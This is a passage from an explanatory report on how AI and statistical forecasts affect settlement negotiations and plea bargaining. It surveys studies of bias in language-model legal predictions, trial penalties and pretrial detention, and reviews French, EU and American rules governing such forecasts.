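Other studies ask language models to decide cases, which shows what assumptions might affect the forecasts they give litigants. Hu and colleagues took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one fact at a time, choosing facts that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or savings, or the judge's age. They tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions. At the least random setting, such a change altered the sentence more than 15% of the time on average. For 14 of the 15 models tested at that setting, more of the facts had a statistically significant effect than chance would explain.

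The direction of the bias often matched what earlier research had found in real courts. Where the defendant's sex affected the predicted sentence, the models generally predicted shorter terms for women. They also tended to predict longer terms for people registered as rural residents. The more accurate models were more biased, as one would expect if both accuracy and bias came from learning what judges do. The counts show that bias was common, but they do not measure how many months it added. The forecasts were also poor, missing the real sentence by 65 months on average. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, so newer and larger ones may behave differently.

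A model can also be less biased than the judges it is meant to predict. *Judge AI* (Posner, 2026) describes an experiment first run on human judges and law students, then repeated on GPT-4o, an older model. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how strongly precedent supported him. Sympathy influenced the judges more than it influenced the students, and GPT-4o behaved more like the students. This is an advantage under the equal-treatment test, but a negotiator who wants to predict a real judge's decision needs a forecast that accounts for sympathy.

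Simulated juries raise a related problem for lawyers who use them to plan a case. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors of different backgrounds in 500 invented criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. The jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose background was opposite to their own. Research on human jurors has found the same tendency, but these cases had no real verdicts to compare with. The instructions also gave each juror a political outlook, so some of the harshness may come from models exaggerating the role. The effect of a statement by the defendant also depended on the model. On a severity scale from 0 to 15, adding one made verdicts about half a point more lenient with Gemini 3 Flash and more than half a point harsher with Qwen3.

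Removing a bias is also harder than finding one. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a program to label Strasbourg cases with the relevant articles of the Convention, then retrained it with a penalty for stereotyped associations, such as linking some groups with warmth or competence. The penalty did not reduce the differences between groups under either of two definitions of fairness. It left accuracy unchanged but made the program's explanations of its answers less reliable. A vendor that says it has removed bias from a program should therefore be able to show group comparisons from before and after the change.

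### Claims unlike anything in the record

An audit by race or sex can miss people whose claims are new. The legal scholar Charlotte Alexander, who led the federal docket study described at the start, argued in 2023 that forecasts repeat old patterns and could leave such people without a lawyer. Her example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2005. Emily B. had given birth to twins while in a relationship with Elisa B. and sought child support after they separated. The statute referred to a "mother" and a "father", and no California court had decided such a case. The court reasoned from earlier disputes about other kinds of families and held that Elisa had to pay.

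Alexander doubts that a forecasting program would have predicted this. It would probably have given Emily a low chance, much as the Supreme Court model described earlier predicted the most common outcome when it had little information. A lawyer who relied on the program might then have turned her away.

Suppose a new kind of claim would pay $200,000 if it won and has a 30% chance of winning. A lawyer who takes a third of the proceeds can expect $20,000, enough to cover $15,000 of work. If a program estimates the chance at 5%, he expects about $3,300 and turns the case down. If every lawyer uses a similar program, the claim never reaches a judge, so there are no court results to show that 5% was too low.

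Alexander thinks this would also harm the law. Courts in common-law countries develop the law by deciding new kinds of dispute, so they depend on lawyers to bring those disputes to them. Cohen and colleagues similarly write that forecasts based on past decisions tie future decisions to the status quo.

Lawyers were turning away difficult claims before they had forecasting software. In research from 2014 and 2015, Alexander and two colleagues found that employment lawyers were moving from discrimination cases to claims for unpaid wages, which were easier to prove. Some people with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer. Forecasts might reinforce this habit, but Alexander also describes how they could weaken it. A firm with a reliable supply of safe cases can take on more of the risky ones, and lawyers might use a program to find a promising kind of claim they had overlooked. She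 knew of no study of how forecasting tools affect which clients lawyers accept.

### A forecast that learns from its own settlements

Feedback can also lower the price of ordinary claims. In a toy model with invented numbers, every claim is worth $100 in court and the first forecast is correct. Each claim settles for 10% less than the forecast, perhaps because claimants need the money quickly. The developer then retrains the program on a mixture of judgments and settlements, treating both as evidence of what a claim is worth. If w is the share of judgments in the mixture and F is the current forecast, then

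next forecast = 100w + 0.9F(1 − w)

If w is 0.1, the first claims settle at $90. The second forecast is 0.1 × $100 plus 0.9 × $90, which is $91, so the next claims settle at about $82. Each forecast is lower than the one before.

| Share of judgments (w) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (judgments only) | $90 | $90 | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| 0.5 | $90 | $86 | $83 | $82 | $82 |
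| 0.1 | $90 | $82 | $75 | $54 | $47 |
| 0 (settlements only) | $90 | $81 | $73 | $35 | $0 |

The fall in this model comes from treating a discounted settlement as the full value of the claim. The courts never change, and nobody intends to lower payments beyond the original 10%. If the discount applied to only one group, that group's settlements would fall while everyone else's stayed at $100. A forecast of plea bargains could similarly carry forward racial disparities in past pleas.

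Several things could stop the decline. A developer who knows that settlements run 10% below the forecast can divide them by 0.9 before training, which keeps the forecast at $100. A claimant's lawyer may also have a rival forecast based only on judgments, which would still be $100. If a trial would cost the claimant $20, she should refuse any offer below $80, and with w at 0.1, offers drop below that in the third round. More claimants would then sue, and their judgments would raise the next forecast. A change in the law can also stop the decline, as the bans on damages tables by race and sex may do if developers stop training on the older awards.

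These corrections work best for people who can afford a trial. If going to court would cost a claimant $60, she would be better off accepting $47 than suing for $100. More trials would also help less if judges based their awards on past cases whose values had already fallen.

No study appears to have observed this kind of feedback in a court system. The closest real example is probably Allstate's regular tuning of Colossus to its own settlements. The regulators reported no institutional underpayment. They should have noticed if the tuning had cut payments as fast as in the bottom row of the table, but they could more easily have missed a slower decline. The settlements Fung and colleagues studied did not fall between 2009 and 2024, but the data do not separate insurers that used such software from those that did not. An insurer with separate settings for each region, as Allstate had, could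 test for feedback directly. It could train the program on judgments alone in half of its regions, then compare offers between the two halves after a few years.

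## Forecasts in plea bargaining

Suppose a defendant weighing a plea offer has a 60% chance of conviction at trial and would get 10 years if convicted. His expected sentence at trial is 6 years, so an offer of 5 years looks good. If a forecast wrongly puts the chance of conviction at 75%, his expected sentence appears to be 7.5 years, and an offer of 7 years looks good even though it is a year longer than his true expected sentence.

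No study appears to have measured how machine forecasts affect the terms of plea bargains. Researchers have measured how lawyers set those terms without such forecasts, and how detention and race affect the result.

### How a plea differs from a settlement

The state is a party to every criminal case, so a defendant always faces a repeat player. The defendant's own lawyer may also be a repeat player, especially if the lawyer is a public defender, but the defendant alone serves any sentence.

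The prosecutor also has some control over the stakes because she chooses the charges. If she adds a charge that raises the likely sentence after trial from 10 years to 15, the expected sentence at a 60% chance of conviction rises from 6 years to 9. The 7-year offer is now better for the defendant than a trial, although the evidence is no stronger and the defendant's forecast was correct. *From Docket Minutes to Case Trajectories* (2026), a study of criminal court records, notes that critics accuse prosecutors of piling up overlapping charges to force pleas.

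A forecast of conviction estimates what a court will decide, which can differ from what actually happened. Suppose a witness has mistakenly identified an innocent man, and he has a 40% chance of conviction. His expected sentence is 4 years, so by this arithmetic it is rational to plead guilty in return for 2 years. If he had assumed that his innocence would protect him, an accurate forecast gives him a reason to plead guilty. The deal is better than the expected result of a trial, but by the test of legal entitlement he should not be punished at all.

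The American Bar Association concluded in 2023 that plea bargaining coerces innocent people into pleading guilty, as Connecticut Public's *The vast majority of criminal cases end in plea bargains* (2023) reported. Filter's *Trial Tax* (2026) describes a man who refused a 15-year plea offer, saying he was innocent, and was sentenced to life. He told the magazine that he might have taken the deal if he had known how unjust the system was.

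The risk of a very long sentence can outweigh a good chance of acquittal. *Plea Bargaining's Uncertainty Problem* describes a San Francisco defendant who faced life in prison on robbery charges because of alleged earlier "strikes". Prosecutors offered to release him within weeks if he pleaded guilty. The defendant accepted, although his lawyer opposed the deal and thought he would probably have won at trial. Even a 10% chance of 40 years in prison comes to an expected 4 years, so a forecast in his favor might not have changed his mind.

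### How large the trial penalty is

The trial penalty determines how confident of acquittal a defendant must be before a trial makes sense. If the sentence after trial would be 57% longer than the plea sentence, the plea sentence is 1/1.57, or 64%, of the trial sentence. Pleading guilty then gives a shorter sentence on average if the chance of conviction is above 64%, and going to trial does if it is lower. This calculation ignores legal fees and the fear of a long sentence, both of which make a plea more attractive.

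| Sentence after trial, compared with the plea | Chance of conviction above which a plea is shorter on average |
|---|---|
| 15% longer | 87% |
| 57% longer | 64% |
| 64% longer | 61% |
| Twice as long | 50% |
| Four times as long | 25% |

The 57% figure comes from a 2020 Vera Institute review, quoted by The Plea Bargaining Blog. The review also found that people who went to trial had 2.7 times the odds of incarceration. The 64% figure is an estimate for federal courts from a 2015 article in the *Mississippi Law Journal*. According to the article's abstract, reproduced in Simple Justice's *The Trial Tax* (2015), leading researchers had put the federal penalty at 3–15%. A defendant with a 75% chance of conviction should therefore plead guilty if the 64% estimate is right, but go to trial if the 3–15% estimate is right.

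Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Distinguishing Plea Discounts and Trial Penalties* criticizes writers for using "trial penalty" for several different comparisons. If a defendant is offered 7 years and has a 60% chance of getting 10 at trial, the sentence after conviction is 43% longer than the offer. But the average result of a trial, counting acquittals as zero, is 6 years, which is shorter than the offer.

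Recent figures from Connecticut suggest a very large trial penalty. In cases from 2015 to 2020, the sentence was worse than the plea offer in 62% of trial convictions, by an average of 14.6 years, according to NACDL's *New Report from Nation's Criminal Defense Bar Highlights Widespread Coercive Plea Bargaining* (2026). NACDL, the national association of criminal defense lawyers, campaigns against the trial penalty. The 14.6-year average leaves out the 38% of convictions with no penalty. If those defendants got exactly what they had been offered, the average across all convictions would be about 9 years.

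For *A (Plea) Offer You Can Refuse* (2026), Abrams, Nguyen and colleagues collected the first plea offers in 23,000 Philadelphia felony cases from 2012 to 2017. The offers that defendants refused proposed longer sentences, on average, than the defendants eventually got, even among those who lost at trial. Prosecutors may open high because they expect to bargain, so the comparison does not show that refusing the final offer was safe.

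Researchers who estimate the trial penalty usually cannot see refused offers, so they assume that these resembled the accepted ones. Suppose accepted offers average 3 years, refused offers average 6, and defendants who refuse and then lose at trial get 5. These defendants appear to get 2 extra years for going to trial, but their sentences are actually a year shorter than the offers they refused. A program trained only on accepted pleas would make the same mistake and make going to trial look more dangerous than it was.

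Experts disagree about which way the usual estimates of the trial penalty err. Johnson reviews the research in *Trials and Tribulations* and thinks it probably understates the penalty. Hafetz and Allenbaugh (2025) argue in *Sentencing Stats Show That the Trial Penalty Is Substantially Overstated* that in the vast majority of white-collar cases, the penalty is much smaller than people believe. A defendant therefore needs an estimate for his own kind of charge. The penalty could also change if a 2026 bill, the Right to Trial Act, becomes law. The bill would give judges more authority to consider whether a sentence punishes someone for going to trial, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *Why FJP Supports the Right to Trial Act (2026)*.

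### Whether pleas follow the expected sentence

A trial forecast can change a plea only if lawyers base pleas on what they expect from a trial. Legal economists generally assume they do. Bibas (2004), in *Plea Bargaining Outside the Shadow of Trial*, called this assumption too simple. He argued that lawyers' pay, skill and workloads also shape pleas, as do bail rules and gaps in what each side knows. Defendants may be overconfident or in denial, and they differ in their attitudes to risk. Bibas thought good lawyers can correct some of these problems but sometimes overcorrect.

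Bushway, Redlich and Norris (2014), in *An Explicit Test of Plea Bargaining in the "Shadow of the Trial"*, tested the model on 835 defense lawyers, 378 prosecutors and 372 judges. All of them read about the same fictional knifepoint robbery, in which the victim lost a watch and wallet and needed five stitches. They could open as many as 31 case files for more detail. The researchers randomly varied whether the files contained a confession, an eyewitness identification and a DNA match, and whether the defendant had a long criminal record. Participants then estimated the chance of conviction and the sentence after trial, and gave the lightest sentence they would accept in a plea deal.

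On average, they put the chance of conviction at 64% and the sentence at 10.2 years. Multiplying each person's two answers gave an average expected sentence of 6.75 years. The average acceptable plea was 6.1 years, about 90% of that. In individual versions of the case, the acceptable plea matched the expected sentence less closely.

| Evidence and record | Chance of conviction | Sentence if convicted | Expected sentence | Acceptable plea |
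|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of evidence, long record | 82% | 12.6 years | 10.5 years | 8.7 years |
| All three, short record | 76% | 8.8 years | 6.9 years | 5.7 years |
| Eyewitness only, short record | 59% | 7.7 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| None of the three, long record | 47% | 11.8 years | 5.7 years | 5.8 years |
| None of the three, short record | 31% | 8.7 years | 2.7 years | 3.3 years |

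The acceptable plea was 17% below the expected sentence in the strongest case and 23% above it in the weakest. Innocent defendants are probably more common in cases with little evidence, so the people with the most to gain from a trial may get the worst offers relative to their expected sentences. The pattern could also come from people avoiding very low and very high answers.

Prosecutors and defense lawyers responded to the strength of the evidence much more than judges did. When the evidence raised the chance of conviction by a tenth, say from 60% to 66%, the acceptable plea sentence rose by about 12% for prosecutors, 8% for defense lawyers and 2% for judges. These estimates correct for people's habit of choosing round numbers such as 50% and 75%. Judges seemed to apply a nearly fixed discount to the trial sentence. This matters if judges are supposed to notice when a plea is too harsh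 for a weak case.

These results allow a rough guess at the effect of a bad forecast. Suppose lawyers treated a forecast like evidence, and it wrongly raised their estimate of the chance of conviction from 60% to 75%. If both sides had put the plea at 5 years, the prosecutor would now put it at about 6.5 years and the defense lawyer at about 6. Lawyers may trust a program less than a DNA match, which would make the effect smaller.

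The survey also supports part of Bibas's argument. The pleas that male defense lawyers considered acceptable were 18% lower than those of their female colleagues, after adjusting for age, experience and jurisdiction. A defendant's plea could therefore depend partly on who represents him. The survey did not reproduce the conditions Bibas thought would distort pleas, since nobody had to negotiate, manage a real caseload or explain an offer to a frightened client.

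Studies of real cases are less favorable to the model. In 2012, Bushway and Redlich used the results of people who were tried to predict what would have happened at trial to people who pleaded guilty. The average plea sentence matched the average expected sentence, but the individual predictions were poor. The estimated chance of conviction was sometimes no higher, or even lower, for defendants who had confessed. Their data were 35 years old and less detailed than modern records, but a machine forecast of a plea case also has to extrapolate from tried cases to untried ones. David Abrams found in 2011 that plea sentences in Cook County, Illinois, were longer on average than the expected sentence at trial.

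### Deciding from a jail cell

For someone held in jail, waiting for a trial is itself a punishment. Suppose a man charged with a minor theft is estimated to have a 30% chance of conviction, and his trial is 60 days away. The prosecutor offers to let him go home today if he pleads guilty. If he refuses, he spends 60 more days in jail whether he wins or loses. A better forecast that puts his chance of conviction at 10% does not shorten the wait. If he were awaiting trial at home, he could refuse to plead guilty without spending those 60 days in jail.

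Many sentences end on the day the court imposes them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that 14,528 of the 66,662 people sentenced in federal courts in fiscal 2025 were sentenced to time already served. About 70% of those 14,528 people were in immigration cases.

The best evidence that detention causes guilty pleas comes from Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang, who studied more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. They relied on the random assignment of bail judges, some of whom release more people than others, so similar defendants can be jailed or released by luck. Release lowered the chance of a guilty plea by 10.8 percentage points and the chance of being found guilty by 14 points, according to the American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018). In an earlier version of the study, *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future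 Crime, and Employment* (2016), they argued that detention weakens a defendant's bargaining position.

Simply comparing detained defendants with others can exaggerate detention's effect on guilty pleas, because courts tend to detain people facing stronger or more serious cases. *From Docket Minutes to Case Trajectories* reports that 77.4% of detained defendants pleaded guilty between 2022 and 2026, compared with 56.8% of those who were not detained. This 21-point gap is nearly twice the effect that Dobbie and colleagues found, though the two studies covered different cases.

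Risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime if released, could affect pleas by changing who is detained. If a score led judges to release 100 more people, and the estimate from Philadelphia and Miami applied to them, about 11 fewer would plead guilty, though this is only a projection. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial in four Utah counties that randomly varied whether judges saw such a score, but it analyzes new crimes and missed court dates rather than guilty pleas.

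### Race and reduced charges

Prosecutors can also make an offer by reducing the charge, and researchers have found racial gaps in these reductions. *Criminalizing Race* (Berdejó, 2018) followed Wisconsin cases from the first charge to conviction and found that white defendants were 25% more likely than Black defendants to have their most serious initial charge dropped or reduced. This is a relative difference, so if 40% of Black defendants had that charge dropped or reduced, 50% of white defendants did. *Racial Disparities in Plea Bargaining in Dane County 2000-2006* (Oliver, 2017) notes that the cases all came from Dane County between 2000 and 2006.

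The gap was wider for minor crimes. Among 30,807 misdemeanor cases, white defendants were over 74% more likely to have every charge that carried possible prison time dropped, dismissed or reduced, according to The Marshall Project's *When Race Tips the Scales in Plea Bargaining* (2017). Berdejó found no such gap for severe felonies or among defendants with prior convictions. He suggested that when prosecutors know little about a defendant, they may use race to guess whether that person will reoffend.

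If he is right, a forecast based on relevant facts could reduce the gap by giving prosecutors better information. But a program trained on these pleas would reproduce the gap, and could accurately predict that a Black first offender will get a worse deal. A prosecutor who used that prediction as the standard for an offer would keep the gap in place. Checking the program's calibration for each group, as described earlier, would not reveal the problem.

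In the Philadelphia study, prosecutors' first offers carried longer sentences for Black defendants, especially those jailed before trial, even after Abrams and colleagues adjusted for detailed facts about the case. Differences in evidence that the records leave out could still contribute to this gap.

### Too few trials to learn from

A program that estimates the chance of conviction at trial has to be trained on cases that went to trial. Of the people sentenced in federal courts in fiscal 2025, only 1,563 had gone to trial. Of these, 67 were in robbery cases, fewer than one for each of the 94 federal districts. In the Eastern District of Wisconsin, one of the 302 people sentenced had gone to trial.

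The figures also leave out everyone a jury acquitted, so if a program were trained on them, every trial in its data would end in a conviction. Even with acquittals included, a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 60 of 100 similar trials ended in conviction, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. If a conviction carries 10 years, the expected sentence is then between 5 and 7 years, which is the whole range of offers in the opening example.

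Including guilty pleas in the data misleads a defendant in the same way that counting default judgments misleads a debtor. Suppose 750 of 1,000 defendants plead guilty, prosecutors drop 150 cases, and 60 of the remaining 100 defendants lose at trial. Overall, 81% of the defendants are convicted, but someone deciding whether to go to trial needs the 60% conviction rate at trial. If he would face 10 years after losing at trial, using 81% instead raises his expected sentence from 6 years to 8.1, partly because so many people before him pleaded guilty.

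Recent research shows that such models are far from useful in plea talks. Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, trained a model on 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized American city to predict what would happen at the next hearing. Its F1 score was 0.99 for first appearances, which are routine, but 0.37 for guilty pleas and 0.28 for trial verdicts. Even these scores relied on giving the model the number of outcomes to predict for each hearing. The model predicted only that a verdict would be reached, not whether it would be guilty. Rosen and Culotta designed it to spot unusual patterns in a court's work and say that nobody should use it to influence a plea.

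Language models that predict verdicts can also be biased towards guilty verdicts. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, attribute this bias to training data in which most defendants are guilty and the facts follow the prosecution's account. They tested models on 3,412 South Korean cases that had ended in acquittal. The best earlier system predicted guilty verdicts in 83% of them. When Jeong and Lee had a language model play a defense lawyer and challenge each step of the reasoning, the figure fell to 17%.

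In a separate test that included guilty defendants, adding the lawyer cut the share of innocent people called guilty from 53% to 11%, but raised the share of guilty people called innocent from 4% to 34%. That may be a good trade for a judge who must presume innocence, but a defendant choosing between a plea and a trial needs an accurate probability. A model that has gone from predicting too many convictions to predicting too many acquittals does not provide one.

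### What prosecutors and defenders could do with forecasts

A search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study of prosecutors or public defenders using forecasts in plea talks, and none of language models advising real defendants on a plea. Offices may be using such tools without publishing anything about them.

*Plea Deal vs. Trial in Federal Court*, a law firm's online lookup tool, gives plea, dismissal, trial and acquittal rates and median sentences for each federal district and type of charge. These are base rates, and defendants who went to trial may have faced worse allegations than those who pleaded guilty. *Smart Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) had language models play drivers who had hit a pedestrian and faced a 60-month license suspension if convicted. It told them whether they had been speeding, the chance of conviction and the suspension offered for a guilty plea, then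 asked whether they would plead guilty. At a 50% chance of conviction, the expected suspension from going to trial is 30 months, so any shorter offer is better on average. The experiment simulated defendants' choices but did not test advice to them.

Public defenders could use a good forecast to find offers worth refusing. In the Bushway survey, the median defense lawyer handled about 150 cases a year, which leaves little time to research each one. If a forecast showed that a 7-year offer exceeded the expected sentence of 6 years, a lawyer could refuse it and ask for 5. A record of past offers would also help, since it might show that the same prosecutor's office usually settles such cases for 4. But the prosecutor has little reason to improve the offer if he knows that she has no time to prepare for trial, or that her client is in jail and desperate to get out.

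Prosecutors could use a different kind of forecast, one that predicts the longest sentence each defendant will accept. Suppose two men face the same charge on the same evidence, each with a 60% chance of getting 10 years at trial. One is at home and will accept no more than 5 years. The other is in jail, worried about his children, and will accept 7. A prosecutor who can't tell them apart might offer both 5 years to avoid a trial. With an accurate forecast, she could offer the second man 7, and he would serve two more years than the first because he was easier to pressure.

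To build such a program, an office would need a record of the offers that defendants accepted and refused. Philadelphia's prosecutors sent and tracked many offers by email and did not consistently store them anywhere else, according to the Urban Institute's *Prosecutorial Discretion and Decisionmaking in Plea Bargaining in Philadelphia* (2022). Abrams and colleagues still assembled first offers for thousands of cases there, so a determined office could overcome poor records.

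A forecast of the chance of conviction could also lead a prosecutor to drop a weak case. If the chance is only 20%, she might decide that the evidence does not justify going on. Or she might offer a plea deal of 18 months. If the charge carries a 10-year sentence, the expected sentence at trial is 2 years, so an innocent defendant might accept the deal.

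## Rules and safeguards for forecasts used in settlement

A judge must accept a plea before a prosecutor's deal can take effect, but an insurer can usually settle an adult's injury claim without outside approval, so no judge sees the sum or the forecast behind it. Legislators have written most rules about AI in the justice system with courts in mind. Those rules do little for a claimant unless they also cover the party she is bargaining with.

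### France's ban on profiling judges

One French law clearly covers private parties, but only for one kind of forecast. Since March 2019, it has forbidden anyone to reuse the identity of a judge or court clerk to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how that person works. The wording, which came from an amendment by the governing party's deputies in the Assemblée nationale, also covers reuse that has this effect unintentionally. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

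A French insurer may still forecast what courts award for a broken leg, but France bans forecasting what a named judge will award. It is unclear how much less accurate the ban makes forecasts. Judges' past records added little to the American forecasts by Lera and colleagues, but the best of Zambrano's single-judge models beat the general model on French custody rulings. The ban also doesn't stop a lawyer from using what she has learned in twenty years in front of the same judge, so the people who lose most from it may be litigants whose lawyers have no such experience.

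The ban is hard to enforce while courts publish judges' names. The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), a judges' union, argued that people can still build statistical models of judges from published decisions. It asked for all judges' and clerks' names to be hidden, as in Luxembourg. A working group reached a similar view almost unanimously in the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025). The group also wanted to hide lawyers' names and keep the ban.

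Article 10 of a 2026 criminal justice bill would have removed the names of judges and clerks from decisions, according to *Amendement N° 6* (Houlié, 2026). Houlié proposed deleting the article because it would make decisions harder to understand and case law harder to analyse, and deputies in the Assemblée nationale adopted his amendment. A joint committee of both chambers met on 8 July to negotiate a final text (Sénat, 2026). Anyone building a forecast from French decisions would need to check the enacted law's rules on names.

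### The gap in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including bias checks on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III. The list includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It also includes systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which means arbitration, mediation and other procedures outside court.

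The Act can probably cover a mediator's forecasting software, but not software an insurer uses to forecast a claim and set its own offer. The phrase about dispute resolution doesn't specify who must be using the system, so a claimant could argue that it covers an insurer's forecast in a mediation. But the insurer is neither a court nor working for one, and the Act's preamble refers to dispute resolution bodies, and only to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. Annex III has a separate entry for insurance, but it concerns pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies, not how insurers value injury claims. A neutral forecast supplied by a court could therefore be subject to heavier duties than a one-sided forecast made by an insurer.

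Annex III is more likely to cover forecasts used by prosecutors, because it also lists systems that law enforcement authorities, including prosecutors, use to profile people during an investigation or prosecution. A program that predicted the longest sentence a particular defendant would accept would probably count, but one that estimated the chance of conviction from the evidence alone might not.

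EU data protection law may do more for civil claimants. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An adjuster who nearly always offers what the software suggests seems to be relying on it in a similar way. It is less clear that an offer counts as a decision, because the claimant can refuse it. People can also ask a company for the personal data it holds on them. But the United Kingdom's version of the law exempts records of the company's intentions in a negotiation with that person if releasing them would harm its position.

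### What lawyers must tell their clients

American lawyers' duties apply directly to private bargaining, but they mostly protect the lawyer's own client. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies existing rules of conduct to generative AI. Under the opinion, a lawyer has to understand the tool's limits and check its output, more thoroughly for riskier tasks. She needs the client's informed consent before putting confidential facts into a tool that learns from what users enter. She also has to consult the client when the output will influence a significant decision, for example when she uses the tool to evaluate likely outcomes.

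Under these rules, a lawyer who advises a client to take $45,000 because a chatbot valued the claim at $50,000 should tell her that the advice is based on the chatbot's valuation. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules. A client who doesn't know about the forecast also can't complain that her lawyer hid it. In Mexico City, private lawyers who received a forecast apparently kept it from their clients, so giving clients a copy directly may work better than relying on lawyers to disclose it.

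The ABA's Formal Opinion 517 (2025) bars a lawyer from following software's advice on which jurors to reject if she knows, or should know, that the result is unlawful discrimination. A lawyer who turns away clients because of a biased forecast might face a similar argument.

Lawyers owe much less to the other side than to their clients. They may not lie about a material fact, but the ABA's model rules generally don't treat an estimate of a claim's value as a statement of fact. An insurer's lawyer whose forecast is $60,000 can therefore call the claim "a $20,000 case". But she would probably be breaking the rule if she said the software had forecast $20,000.

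### Insurance regulators

American insurance regulators have the clearest authority over software that values claims. Most states have a version of a model law against unfair claims practices, which requires insurers to try in good faith to settle fairly once liability is reasonably clear. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners added a model bulletin on AI, which about half of the states have adopted in some form. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to have a written program for governing their AI, test for errors and unfair discrimination, and provide records on request. The bulletin covers claims as well as pricing and applies to software bought from a vendor.

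Colorado went further in 2021 with a statute that bars insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex or other protected traits. The statute covers claims management. The state began with detailed rules for life insurers and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025.

These rules do not give the claimant the forecast, and she often can't enforce them herself. California's supreme court ruled in 1988, for example, that a person injured by an insured driver cannot sue the driver's insurer under the state's unfair-practices statute. Such a claimant depends on a regulator, which tends to look at a company's practices as a whole. When regulators investigated Allstate's use of Colossus, they made no finding about whether any one person had received a fair sum.

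### When a judge reviews the deal

Judges review some settlements, including those in class actions, where a few people sue on behalf of many and most of those affected take no part in the negotiations. US federal judges may approve a class settlement only if they find it "fair, reasonable, and adequate". They must consider the costs, risks and delay of going to trial, and whether the deal treats class members equitably relative to each other.

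A forecast is obvious evidence for a judge deciding whether to approve a class action settlement. In *Reynolds v. Beneficial National Bank* (2002), a federal appeals court criticized a trial judge for approving a settlement without estimating the possible outcomes of a trial and their probabilities. But by the time of the approval hearing, the lawyers on both sides want the settlement approved. Suppose a class would receive $100 million if it won at trial, and the lawyers show the judge a forecast that gives it a 15% chance of winning. A $14 million settlement then looks close to the expected award of $15 million. If the true chance is 30%, the expected award is $30 million and class members are giving up more than half of it, but only an objector has a reason to point this out. A judge could appoint an independent expert to test the forecast and have the parties pay for it.

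In England and Wales, a settlement of a child's claim is valid only if a court approves it, and the judge normally receives a lawyer's written opinion on whether the sum is reasonable. Many American states have similar requirements, some only for settlements above a certain amount. The approval process is a good opportunity to check a forecast, because the lawyer has to give reasons. But the judge usually sees only one side's account, and a lawyer who relied on a poor forecast may repeat its error in the opinion.

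Before accepting a guilty plea, a US federal judge must speak to the defendant in person at a hearing, check that he understands his rights and the possible penalties, and make sure that the plea is voluntary and has a factual basis. The judge doesn't have to compare the offer with the expected sentence at trial, and the rules forbid her to take part in the bargaining. She could easily accept a plea based on a greatly overestimated chance of conviction.

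Courts sometimes grant relief for a lawyer's bad advice. In *Lafler v. Cooper* (2012), a defendant had refused a plea offer of about four to seven years after his lawyer told him that prosecutors could not prove intent to murder because the victim had been shot below the waist. He went to trial and received a minimum sentence of more than 15 years. The Supreme Court held that such advice can violate the right to a competent lawyer, but added that a wrong prediction about a trial is not necessarily incompetent. A defendant misled by software would probably have to show that his lawyer was careless in relying on it.

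### Opening the records

The most common proposal is to give everyone the data that repeat players already have. Engstrom describes a plan by the legal scholar Stephen Yeazell for public databases that would list where each case was filed, the damages claimed and the sum paid. Another proposal would require injury lawyers who work for a share of the proceeds to disclose information about their cases.

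Courts would pay to collect and publish the records, and some would lose the fees they charge for access. The main objection is that parties would lose confidentiality. A company may pay more to settle quietly, and an injured person may not want her neighbors to know how much she received. Publishing sums without names would partly address this. The records would still omit claims that settle before anyone sues, unless insurers also had to report them.

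Open data can also favor those who can pay to analyze it. After companies complained that judgments exposed sensitive business information, the French working group proposed removing company names as well as personal names from the free version of court decisions, and selling fuller versions to professional users under licence. A debt collector or insurer could then buy the fuller records, while a debtor using the free version couldn't look up how often that collector loses contested cases.

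Complete records would mainly let outsiders check a forecast that they now have to take on trust. That would be useful, but it would not ensure that a claimant gets a good forecast, and it would not correct the selection effect or the low settlements of people who needed money quickly.

### Free forecasts from the court

A court could give both sides the same forecast. This remedy has the best evidence, because the Mexico City calculator raised same-day settlements among workers who received the forecast themselves. The court would have to pay to build and update the program and to have someone explain the results. Engstrom considers publicly funded legal technology politically unlikely in the United States.

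The main objection is that a court's forecast carries authority even when it is wrong. Both sides may treat it as a ruling, and a judge who has seen it may find it hard to decide the case afresh. English family courts address the second problem in disputes over money after divorce. A judge can tell the couple what a court would probably order, but if they don't settle, a different judge holds the final hearing. Courts that issue forecasts could likewise assign the final hearing to a judge who hasn't seen them.

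A warning on the page is not enough to address the first problem. The sheet should give a range and the number of similar cases, and print the legal entitlement beside the forecast, as the Mexican sheet did. Without the entitlement, the tenant owed $3,000 by statute would see only the $1,000 that local judges usually award. The court also has to give the sheet to the litigant in person.

### Showing the forecast to the other side

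Courts could instead order a party to reveal its own forecast. In the United States, such an order would face objections under the work product doctrine, which protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). Protection for a lawyer's opinions is nearly absolute, but an opponent with a compelling need can sometimes obtain factual material.

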